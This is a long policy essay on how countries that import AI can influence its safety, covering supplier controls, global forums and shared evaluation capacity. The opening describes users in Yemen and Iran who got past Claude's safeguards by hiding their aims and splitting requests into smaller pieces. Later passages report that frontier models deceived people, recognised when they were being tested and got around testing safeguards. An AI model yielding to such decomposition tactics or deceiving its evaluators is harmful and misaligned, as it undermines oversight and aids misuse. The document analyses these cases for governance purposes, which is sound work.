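Countries that import the same model also import its faults, including weaknesses in its safeguards. The threat report describes two examples. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests from a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons, but some succeeded after the group hid its aims and split the work across separate sessions. An operator in Iran used similar tactics to seek help with malicious software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the operator split them into smaller pieces.

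The weakness was in the supplier's safeguards and did not depend on Yemen's or Iran's oversight, so anyone with access could try to exploit it. Stronger oversight in Kenya would not have removed it, but a fix by Anthropic would protect users of the hosted model everywhere.

Some shared faults will appear first where people use a model in an unusual way or in a less common language. If Claude gave a dangerous answer only in Swahili, testers in Nairobi who found the fault could protect people in Tanzania and Uganda as well as Kenya. Their discovery would help Canadians less, unless it revealed a general way around the safeguards. There is good evidence that models behave differently across languages, but less evidence that one undetected fault has already caused serious harm in many countries at once.

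### The case for controlling a few suppliers

If the largest risks come from frontier models, a small number of governments and companies could control most of the risk without waiting for every country to train evaluators. Chesterman observes that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the invented example above, five developers with a 2% risk each would together pose a risk of about 10%. Checking five developers thoroughly should be much easier than building competent agencies in 50 countries.

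The location of computing power supports this argument. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins mapped where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips to the public. They called the countries with chips suited to developing models the "Compute North", and those with chips more useful for running them the "Compute South". A third group, the "Compute Desert", had no public cloud chips for AI. A government can regulate data centres on its own territory, so the countries in the Compute North are best placed to supervise training.

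The map is an imperfect guide to control because it covers public cloud services, not the private clusters that some developers use, and predates much of the construction in the Gulf. A data centre in one country may also belong to a company in another, which gives both governments some influence over it. But these limits affect which countries are on the list more than they affect the conclusion that the list is short.

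Supplier controls also work where there is no other oversight. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude for work on making bird flu better adapted to mammals. The company's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so all the conversations took place on weaker ones. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models gave limited, largely clerical help, though it was judging its own product. The blocking did not require any action by the researcher's government.

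An evaluation of a frontier model is also a best-shot good, because other countries can use the result. On this view, Ghana would do better to spend its money on cybersecurity or clinics than on repeating a test that Britain has already run in English.

### How open-weight models weaken it

Controlling a few AI suppliers works best while people still need them. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for the intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a local model inside the country and no longer needed Claude. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped their further work with Claude, but the intelligence service kept its system.

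Other operators also had alternatives to Claude. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to develop software for attacking air defences was running a separate model on an internal network. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. The biology platform regained access to Claude within days of a ban, and could already send refused questions to more permissive models. The NCSC's mention of cheap open models suggests that ordinary attackers increasingly have alternatives too.

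Restricting access to computing power also does less to limit the use of models than their training. A developer may need a very large data centre to train a model, but someone who downloads it can run it on far fewer chips, and a small model may fit on one computer. The map by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins is therefore a better guide to who can supervise the next generation of models than to who can misuse the current one.

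Defenders of concentrated control can reasonably reply that a few companies also train the leading open-weight models, so their governments could require dangerous-capability tests before the weights are published. This would be the most efficient point to intervene. However, the United States and China would have to apply similar limits, and a single careless release would defeat those limits because nobody can recall the copies.

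Some countries' evaluators matter more than others', even when models are open-weight. If someone in a poorly governed country downloads a model to attack a foreign bank, the outcome depends on the bank's defences and on whether police in the attacker's country will help, and hardly at all on whether local officials tested the model first. Bank defences and police cooperation are both forms of oversight that don't require a national AI safety institute.

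### Where late adopters matter most

Late adopters matter most to other countries where they can see or stop something that nobody else can. The clearest example is misuse in local languages, especially for neighbours who speak the same language and use the same models. Late adopters also matter when someone on their territory uses a downloaded model against victims abroad, because no supplier can cut off access, and when one of their companies holds other countries' data or supplies their software. India matters much more than Malawi in this last respect, because banks around the world depend on Indian software.

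Oversight in most countries has little effect on accidents in frontier training, what the next frontier model can do, or the decision to release it. Kenya could build an excellent testing institute and still have almost no influence over any of these. The exception is a country that hosts enough computing power to train such a model, so oversight in the UAE matters more to the rest of the world than its small population would suggest.

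Biological weapons are harder to classify. The weakest-link rule could apply to every country, because a person anywhere could misuse a downloaded model and one success might be enough for a global disaster. But that person would need more than the model, so controlling laboratories and dangerous materials in each country may do more to prevent an attack than a national ability to test AI. The biology cases in Anthropic's report involved working scientists with institutional support, several of them in state-backed programmes.

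A Canadian government that cared only about Canadians would therefore focus first on the safety practices of American and Chinese AI developers, and then on basic cybersecurity in the countries and companies that Canadian networks connect to. Self-interest would give it much less reason to care whether a Kenyan health chatbot gives the right dose in Swahili, even though a wrong dose may be the AI risk that matters most to a parent in Kenya.

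## What do late adopters want from global agreements, and what can they get?

Countries that import most of their AI are loosely called late adopters, though some adopted it early. In global agreements, they mainly ask for access, trained staff and a part in writing the rules. A Kenyan minister, for example, might support an agreement to get a health chatbot that works in Swahili, while a Canadian minister might support the same agreement to make frontier models safer. Since 2024, late adopters have gained seats in several new forums, but these have brought little money and no firm guarantee that suppliers will keep serving them.

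### Who takes part

A widely quoted count of participation comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), published that September. The body's experts took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN member states had endorsed each one:

- the AI principles of the OECD (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
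- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declaration of the Bletchley Park summit (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024)

Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
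|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 (89%) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 (81%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7. No other country could have had one, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 is more informative than the figure of seven, but it partly reflects which countries were invited. The count also leaves out two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, on which every member state had a vote.

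Lack of technical ability doesn't fully explain the absences. Nine of the 118 absent countries were among the 60 leading AI nations, according to draft slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

Participation has widened since 2024, as the main gatherings and declarations show.

| Forum or text | Date | Who took part or signed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit | February 2025 | 58 countries, including China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom |
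| New Delhi AI Impact Summit | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN member states |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 founding countries |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Six countries at first, nine a day later |

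The broadest texts in the table require the least of their signatories. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the February 2025 signatories wanted wider access to AI and less market concentration. The New Delhi declaration was also voluntary. India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, a survey by a Lebanese charity, describes a shift in the summits' focus from risk to access, in which politicians now argue about computing power, data and capacity while technical bodies and the UN deal with safety.

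### What the UN has set up

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states with companies, researchers and campaigners. Some experts who discussed it afterwards saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The UN General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

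A separate scientific panel has 40 experts from all five UN regions and a three-year term. In its first report, it estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. A government with no AI scientists of its own can use the panel's work to learn about the technology for free, but still has to work out what to ask for.

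The panel and the dialogue carry out two of the seven recommendations that the advisory body made in 2024. Another recommendation, a global fund for AI, would probably matter more to a poor country, but progress on funding has been slower. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, recalls that when governments discussed its ideas at a UN summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that by November 2025 the Secretary-General had sent the General Assembly a report on options for voluntary financing.

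### China's organisation and the Paris Call

China has offered a new institution headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Russia among the founders. The agreement's stated aims are cooperation and global governance that keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, which almost any government could support. Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to build their own AI capability, in contrast to an exclusive club.

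Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were unimpressed. They saw no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments, and some thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open-weight models. These are early impressions, given anonymously only a week after the signing.

The Paris Call has more substance but fewer signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway on 9 November, and noted that others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory and the only one that isn't a high-income country.

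Sierra Leone could gain something from the agreement. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results. A country with no evaluators could read these for free. But the promised tests cover frontier models and focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would not show whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language. The agreement also provides no money for training staff, and it relies on "competent national authorities", which many countries lack, to set or recognise safety standards.

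The Paris Call also places only weak limits on companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it sets no shared risk limits, that the French group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The September call proposed stricter measures. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards, and the leaders behind it wanted mandatory tests and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

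### Does development or safety come first?

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits the view that importing countries care most about access, but doesn't prove it, because the result combines rich and poor governments. The two priorities can also overlap, since a programme that trains evaluators serves both.

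Those who distrust the safety agenda are concerned first with who writes the rules. Okolo and Raji argue that economic power and the power to set rules reinforce each other. A country with large AI companies and leading universities supplies the experts who write the standards, and they write with conditions at home in mind. Other countries follow those standards because they want to sell to that market or have none of their own to propose, though the standards may suit them badly. For example, the African Union's strategy counts electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of local knowledge among the risks of AI, whereas the European Union's law sorts systems by level of risk.

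Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, warn that small countries may have to pay for elaborate regulation while their ministries and companies still depend on foreign cloud services and consultants. Strict rules may also leave large foreign suppliers with less competition, because a start-up in Accra can't spread the cost of compliance over hundreds of millions of users as they can. And officials who spend their time on rare catastrophes have less time for access to AI, local languages and the harms that people already suffer.

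This is a good argument against copying a whole European-style AI law. It is much weaker against rules that apply only to frontier models, because no start-up in Accra trains a model that large. Chesterman also observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory and oppose specific proposals in practice, which would be odd behaviour if they expected the rules to protect them. (They could still benefit from a rule that they had opposed, if it hurt smaller rivals more.)

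Frontier rules could do real harm to importers by reducing the supply of open-weight models. If a testing duty persuaded developers to stop publishing weights, the Accra start-up would lose a cheap model that it can adapt and run itself. The Paris signatories recognised the danger of people stripping the safeguards from such models and wanted to preserve the benefits of open development, but they did not explain how to address the danger without losing the benefits.

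### Six reasons for poorer countries to care about advanced AI

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that advanced AI should concern the Global South as well as rich countries. They define the Global South as more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Most of them have ties to the ILINA Program, a research programme that Abungu coordinates, or to other AI governance groups.

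Their economic argument starts from the fact that many developing countries have grown by selling the products of cheap labour abroad. AI can already do some of the office work that foreign companies send to these countries, such as telemarketing and IT support, and AI in robots may later do factory work. If machines become cheaper than workers abroad, companies will bring the work home. The exporting countries would then lose income, while most of the gains would go to the countries that develop and use AI best. Poorer governments would have less money for schools and hospitals, and even less bargaining power.

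Abungu and colleagues add five other dangers:

- Armed conflicts could become larger, more frequent and more severe. Africa alone had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020.
- Repressive governments could become harder to remove.
- People could face manipulation on a new scale.
- Local cultures could lose further ground to dominant ones.
- Developers might fail to keep advanced models in line with human values, which could cause great loss of life, possibly even human extinction.

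Myanmar has been cited as a country where internet access spread faster than society could adjust to it. Fewer than 1% of its people had internet access in 2011, and about 44% had it by 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn money, but social media also spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt the safety agenda, because five of the six dangers could arise from models that do exactly what their users want. An obedient model could replace the staff of a call centre in Nairobi or help a dictator watch opponents, and no test for loss of control would prevent either. The paper therefore gives developing countries strong reasons to care about frontier AI, but weaker reasons to accept rules that deal only with catastrophes. The economic forecast is also uncertain. The World Bank finds that developing countries have fewer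 jobs with tasks that AI can do, which may protect them for a while, and cheap AI could help their own companies grow.

The sixth danger is different because no country could opt out of it. Bengio told the Geneva meeting that tests had shown frontier models could deceive people and recognise when someone was testing them, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, an account by the UN information office UNRIC. If he is right to worry, Malawi has as much to lose as Canada. Governments like Malawi's may still reasonably leave the problem to others if they can't influence the outcome.

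### What importing countries can bargain with

Abungu and colleagues want everyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever leverage they have over the development of advanced AI, but the main sources of leverage are quite unequally distributed.

| Asset | Who has it | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| UN votes | Every state; Africa has 54 of 193 | General Assembly resolutions do not bind companies or, in most cases, states |
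| Markets | India, Brazil, Indonesia and regional groups | Most countries are too small to bargain alone |
| Data | Countries with languages and records that suppliers lack | Companies can collect public text without a deal |
| Minerals | Exporters such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo | They need the income, and much of the refining happens in China |
| Energy and capital | The Gulf states | Their data centres need American chips |
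| Legitimacy | Any country whose signature makes an agreement look global | The hosts may want only the signature |

India is in the best position because it has several things to offer. Cai and Guan point to its large market, its experience with digital identity and payment systems, and its membership in both the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. India's market has already helped it get Claude hosted locally. A small Caribbean state can offer its vote and its signature on an agreement, but perhaps little else.

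Even powerful countries value legitimacy. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence argued that rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom and to handle incidents that span several jurisdictions. A country can therefore ask for something in return before it signs.

Technical staff make each of these assets more valuable. Cai and Guan report that government agencies lack people who can evaluate models, write procurement contracts and enforce rules. A delegation without such people may agree to tests in "major languages" and learn only later that the term excludes Yoruba. It also can't easily tell whether free computing time is worth more than early access to a model, or whether a supplier has kept its promises. Countries with more skills can combine suppliers and rules to suit themselves, while those with fewer often have to accept what they are offered.

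The number of forums makes the shortage of specialists worse. Between mid-June and late July 2026, officials could have attended a G7 summit, an American meeting on AI supply chains, the Global Dialogue, two other UN gatherings in Geneva, the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings. Three of these overlapped in one week. A ministry with two AI specialists could not have followed them all, and it probably needed those specialists for other work too.

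In talks on military AI, a majority of states can achieve little without the states that build the technology. Chesterman recounts that campaigners and academics began pressing for international rules around 2009, and that a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on such weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Most of the states that voted for it build no advanced autonomous weapons. Russia, which does build them, voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution did not ban anything, and the main UN talks on these weapons work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty there. The majority can keep the subject on the agenda and make some uses of AI look shameful, which may have some effect over time.

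### Access in return for safety commitments

A global agreement could give importing countries more by copying the exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept international inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and were promised help in using it, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

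An AI version might require Kenya to register its large data centres, admit inspectors, report serious incidents and prosecute people who use downloaded models to attack targets abroad. Supplier countries would license chips for Kenya, train its evaluators and guarantee access to hosted models, with a notice period before any withdrawal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something like these supplier commitments when he called in Geneva for "locked-in access" for developing countries.

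Trading chips and guaranteed access for safety commitments works only if each side has something the other wants. A state that could have built a nuclear weapon gave up a lot by promising not to. Kenya can't train a frontier model, so its promise not to train a dangerous one is worth almost nothing to the United States. Incident reports and help from its police would be worth more, though perhaps not enough to get chips and guaranteed access in return. The exchange makes most sense for a country that could host dangerous training, such as the UAE, which already has a version of it in its chip and security agreements with the United States.

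Suppliers must also be able to withhold what they offer. Nuclear exporters eventually agreed on common conditions for their sales. The United States and China are instead competing to supply AI, and a country that refused American conditions could download a Chinese open-weight model. A threat to withhold supply would be more credible for chips and the strongest hosted models than for AI in general.

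Inspection is also difficult. Inspectors can measure uranium and could probably find a very large data centre from its electricity use, but they can't count copies of a downloaded model.

The importers have their own reasons for doubt. The Fable 5 order and the short-lived rules on chip exports showed how quickly American policy can change. An American guarantee would need to include a penalty for breaking it, such as compensation or a right to keep running the model locally. Many non-nuclear states also complain that the nuclear powers never kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They might expect the same from an AI agreement if the United States and China accepted no limits on their own developers.

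India tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their ban on civilian nuclear trade. This suggests that a country with a very large market may get the benefits of a global AI agreement without accepting its commitments, an option small countries would not have.

Chesterman doubts that governments will create ambitious institutions without a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections, was created after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He cites the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer as an example of faster action but sees no comparable consensus on AI.

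### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different exchange in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models, checking whether each country's laws and regulators meet minimum standards for AI. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting important inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

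Suppose a software company in Nairobi sells an AI service to German hospitals. Inspectors from the new organisation would visit Kenya's regulator and check whether it has the legal power to investigate the company, enough staff to do so, and a record of acting on what it finds. If Kenya failed the inspection, the company would lose its German customers, even if the company itself had been careful. Kenyan exporters would then press their government to improve its oversight.

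Trager and colleagues model their proposal on existing bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and banking. The banking example is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It put Nigeria and South Africa on its "grey list" in February 2023 and removed them in October 2025, after both made reforms. This kind of pressure can change what middle-income countries do. It can also hurt them, since foreign banks become more cautious about anyone based in a listed country.

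The design has advantages for safety because it gives countries a reason to join and doesn't require an international body to see trade secrets or inspect every company. But it needs agreed standards, which evaluators are still developing, and customs officials who know which goods contain AI. Although that is easy to tell for a chatbot subscription, it is very hard for a shirt whose manufacturer used AI to plan deliveries. Importing countries could also challenge a ban under trade law.

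The largest weakness is that the rules would be hard to enforce against powerful countries. In an order of June 2026, the American president asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the arrangement is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licensing. If the organisation required binding rules, the United States might fail to meet its standards, but Germany and Japan seem unlikely to ban American software in response. Banning a Kenyan company's software would be much easier, although Kenya adds far less to the danger of a frontier accident.

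A fairer version would set duties according to the risk a country can create. A country that hosts no large training runs would have to protect its networks, report incidents and investigate crime. A country with frontier developers would also have to test models before release. Rich members would have to pay for help before imposing any penalty, because poorer countries may be unable to afford inspectors. Certification could then give importing countries the trained staff they want, but without those terms it would confirm Okolo and Raji's fears about rules written by others.

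### One bloc or many small coalitions

Cai and Guan think the countries of the Global South are unlikely to form a single bloc in the near term, because they differ enormously in capability, depend on different suppliers (some on American cloud services, others on Chinese infrastructure), and want different things from rules. Such a bloc would have well over a hundred votes and most of the world's people, so small countries that are weak alone might do better in it.

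Cai and Guan sort these countries into four types. Most African Union members put development first. The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN balance the rules of several larger powers. India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia seek more control over their own technology. Pacific and Caribbean island states rely on templates from regional bodies and UNESCO.

The events of 2026 mostly support them. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, in June, and signed the agreement for China's new organisation in July. It evidently saw no need to choose a side. Few African countries joined the Chinese organisation, and only Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call. After the Fable order, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, which is a more practical concern than loyalty to a bloc.

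The typology warrants caution. Cai and Guan examined about 22 countries and several regional organisations, out of more than 150 economies, and acknowledge that they partly estimated countries' capabilities. They count the Gulf states and Singapore as part of the Global South. A group that includes both Singapore and Fiji is bound to look divided, whereas poorer African and Asian importers might have more in common. Cai and Guan presented the report at China's World AI Conference, and it describes Chinese initiatives favourably, although its doubts about a united South don't obviously serve Chinese policy.

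Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. Countries would take each issue to the forum that suits it best, for example computing costs to the G20 and ethics to UNESCO. This cooperation has begun, but they admit that most of it is declarations and working groups. It has produced few shared funds, joint purchases or agreements to accept each other's standards.

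Some of their own proposals would be expensive. They want at least one shared computing centre in each region, with no fewer than 10,000 high-end chips and cheap computing time for the poorest countries. They suggest that the World Bank, regional development banks, UN agencies and the more capable Southern countries arrange the financing together.

An easier proposal is to put clauses in contracts that prevent suppliers from locking their customers in. A dozen health ministries could agree to demand the same terms, including the right to take their data elsewhere and to test in local languages. Together they might be a market worth keeping, even for a large American or Chinese company. They could do this without a treaty or a common position on China, but each ministry would need at least one person who could tell whether the supplier had complied.

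## Can countries share the capacity to evaluate AI?

Countries can share the most expensive parts of an AI evaluation, such as computing power and technical staff. Knowledge of local languages and services is harder to share, and only a government can order changes to the systems it runs. The Network of AI safety institutes already divides some of this work among ten members. Since 2025, African researchers and officials have proposed or opened several centres that could bring in more countries.

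### Which steps countries can share

Suppose the health ministry in the earlier example wants a full evaluation of its text-message service after the nurse found that it gave the wrong dose of malaria medicine for small children. The work has six steps.

| Step | What countries can share | What the ministry's own country has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Lists of known dangers and past incidents | Knowledge of which mistakes would do most harm there |
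| Writing the tests | Methods, software and general medical questions | Questions in local languages that follow local treatment rules |
| Getting access | Negotiations with the model's supplier | Permission to examine the ministry's system and records |
| Running the tests | Chips, engineers and software | Very little, unless patients' data can't leave the country |
| Judging the answers | Scoring guides and automated graders | Nurses who speak the language and can check the graders |
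| Acting on the results | Advice, and warnings to other countries | Legal authority to correct or stop the service |

Running the tests is the easiest step to share, because the same computers can test a model in Swahili or French, as Singapore's did for the Network's language test. Countries also gain from seeking access together, since a supplier might offer more to a body representing dozens of governments than to one small ministry.

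Countries can find it hard to share the choice of which risks to test. If a joint institute puts cyberattacks first, it may never test AI advice on malaria doses. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of influence over an evaluation. One partner may set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, while another contributes questions or translations under those rules. Only the partner that sets the rules can decide what the evaluation is for.

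Sharing equipment helps only if equipment is what a partner lacks. Adan and colleagues describe a Spanish-led study that tested a model for reading ultrasound scans of unborn babies. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten African co-authors received credit for collecting images. The whole study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card, but the published paper records no African role in the design or the analysis.

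### The Network since 2024

The United States founded the Network in November 2024 and was its first chair. The Kenya News Agency reported that members at the founding meeting discussed AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models and the risks of advanced systems. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only middle-income country.

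In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Measurement is a narrower aim than safety, and members that disagree about which risks matter can still agree on how to measure a model. But the aim isn't politically neutral for every member. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its part in the Network should help "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government that buys Chinese models might reasonably want to check an unfavourable result for itself, which it can do only if the Network publishes enough detail.

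The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* guides outside evaluators through one common kind of work, in which they run existing tests on a model and software grades the answers. It recommends that they decide what to measure, choose tests that measure it, find the prompts that bring out the model's real ability, and log and debug each run. It also recommends comparing the automated grades with people's judgements on a representative sample. This check matters because automated graders were often too lenient in the joint tests.

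The guidance leaves out much of the hardest work for an evaluator in Kano or Nairobi, including how to write new tests, interpret results, attack a model's safeguards and evaluate agents. Few good tests exist in Hausa, so a Nigerian team would have to start by writing them.

Some members have begun to fill these gaps in separate papers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Singapore's institute covers tests of whole systems, and Canada's discusses what evaluators should publish. France's advises teams with little time, money or access to identify the decision that the test will inform, start with a cheap test, and test further only if it finds something. A health ministry choosing between two chatbots could follow that advice with a few hundred questions and a handful of nurses.

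The Network remains a forum for discussing methods and running joint exercises. It can't compel a company to submit a model, and it doesn't approve products that other countries could buy with confidence.

### What Kenya contributes and what it receives

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the Network's three published joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Each number below is a count of these exercises.

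| Member | Had a recorded role | Led all or part | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States, Japan (each) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second test, Kenya graded and analysed Swahili answers. In the third, which tested agents, it also wrote fraud tasks. France was the only other member outside the leading group to add new tasks. But Singapore ran and scored Kenya's tasks using its own platform and scoring instructions. So the people best able to notice the automated graders' mistakes in Swahili had little control over those graders.

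In return, Kenya received experience, a say in some of the tasks, and co-author credit on each report for four of its staff. The reports don't mention Kenya receiving computing power, lasting access to models, or the right to repeat the tests or reuse the material. If a supplier released a new model next month, Kenya might have to wait for another joint exercise to learn how the model behaves in Swahili.

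Low income doesn't fully explain this division of labour. Canada has no recorded model runs either, and it could certainly afford them. Kenya and Canada may have chosen to specialise in languages, and a published report can omit work that a member did. Kenya could probably repeat the language test without anyone's permission, because both models in it were open-weight and Singapore's testing software is publicly available. It would still need rented chips, the prompts and engineers with time for the work.

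Adan and colleagues suggest terms that would give participants more. Each member would lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including the scoring. Each would also get direct access to models and computing for a period set in writing, and could publish separately and keep using the tests it helped to build. Most of these terms would require little from the leading institutes. Kenya's fraud tasks would be a natural place to start, since Kenya chose the subject and could learn to run and score the tests with help from Singapore.

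It also matters whether Kenya has a lasting institution that could take on this work. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Kenya was the only Network member without a dedicated safety institute. Adan and colleagues refer to a Kenyan institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record that it has its own computing power.

### Which shared centres exist and which are plans

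Two proposals would create a testing body for all of Africa. Segun and colleagues want an African AI Safety Institute, with tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum for at least ten years. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, Brookings, 2025) proposes starting with a working group under the Africa AI Council, which was endorsed in Kigali. A permanent task force would follow and help countries set up their own units.

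Governments and universities have also started their own work. Capital FM Kenya reported that Kenya was preparing a declaration with countries including Australia and Britain. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes a research centre at the University of Cape Town. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) covers a new centre in one of Africa's smallest countries.

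| Body | Main job | Host and money | Access to models | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African AI Safety Institute | Tests, research and policy for the continent | None named | Would seek computing power to test frontier models | Proposed in 2025 |
| Task force under the Africa AI Council | Check that models in use meet safety standards | Host undecided; no budget | No plan given | Proposed in May 2025 |
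| Kenya's regional initiative | Cooperation on AI safety, especially for children | Kenyan government; no budget announced | No plan announced | Declaration in preparation in September 2026 |
| Cape Town hub | Research on AI safety and security | University of Cape Town; Canadian and British aid | None announced | Launched in November 2025 |
| Eswatini centre | Training and standards, then testing | Eswatini Standards Authority and its partner, AICE Africa | None announced | Launched in October 2026; laboratory only proposed |

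The Cape Town hub and the Eswatini centre have opened, but neither appears to test AI for other governments yet. The Eswatini centre will begin with its host's own operations. It may later offer certificates, but only once it has reliable methods, qualified staff and accreditation. One of the standards it plans to use, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. As Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out, a certificate under that standard doesn't show how any one system behaves, so a parent couldn't use it to check whether a chatbot gives the right dose of medicine.

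Independence could also be a problem in Eswatini. The partners are building an AI platform, EswasaOne, that will handle some of the standards authority's certification and inspection work. If the new laboratory tests that platform, the partners will be checking their own product.

The proposed task force has a different conflict of interest. Wiaterek and colleagues expect the Africa AI Council to promote innovation and avoid heavy regulation. A testing team under such a council might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed a large investor. Wiaterek and colleagues recognise that the team's autonomy is an open question, and they want the initial working group to be independent enough to cooperate with others.

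The African AI Safety Institute has the broadest mandate, but its description begins with testing locally developed models rather than imported ones. Segun and colleagues also want it to evaluate frontier models, and they suggest that the yearly forum negotiate jointly with suppliers. The forum may be as important as the laboratory, because chips are of little use for testing a hosted model if the supplier limits access.

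Singapore has shown that a regional exercise can test AI systems without a permanent institution. Its AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge tested systems in ten languages across nine countries, using a list of cultural biases suited to the region, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Kenya or South Africa could organise something similar with its neighbours long before the African Union agrees on a host for an institute. But the results of a single exercise go out of date quickly, so someone would have to repeat it.

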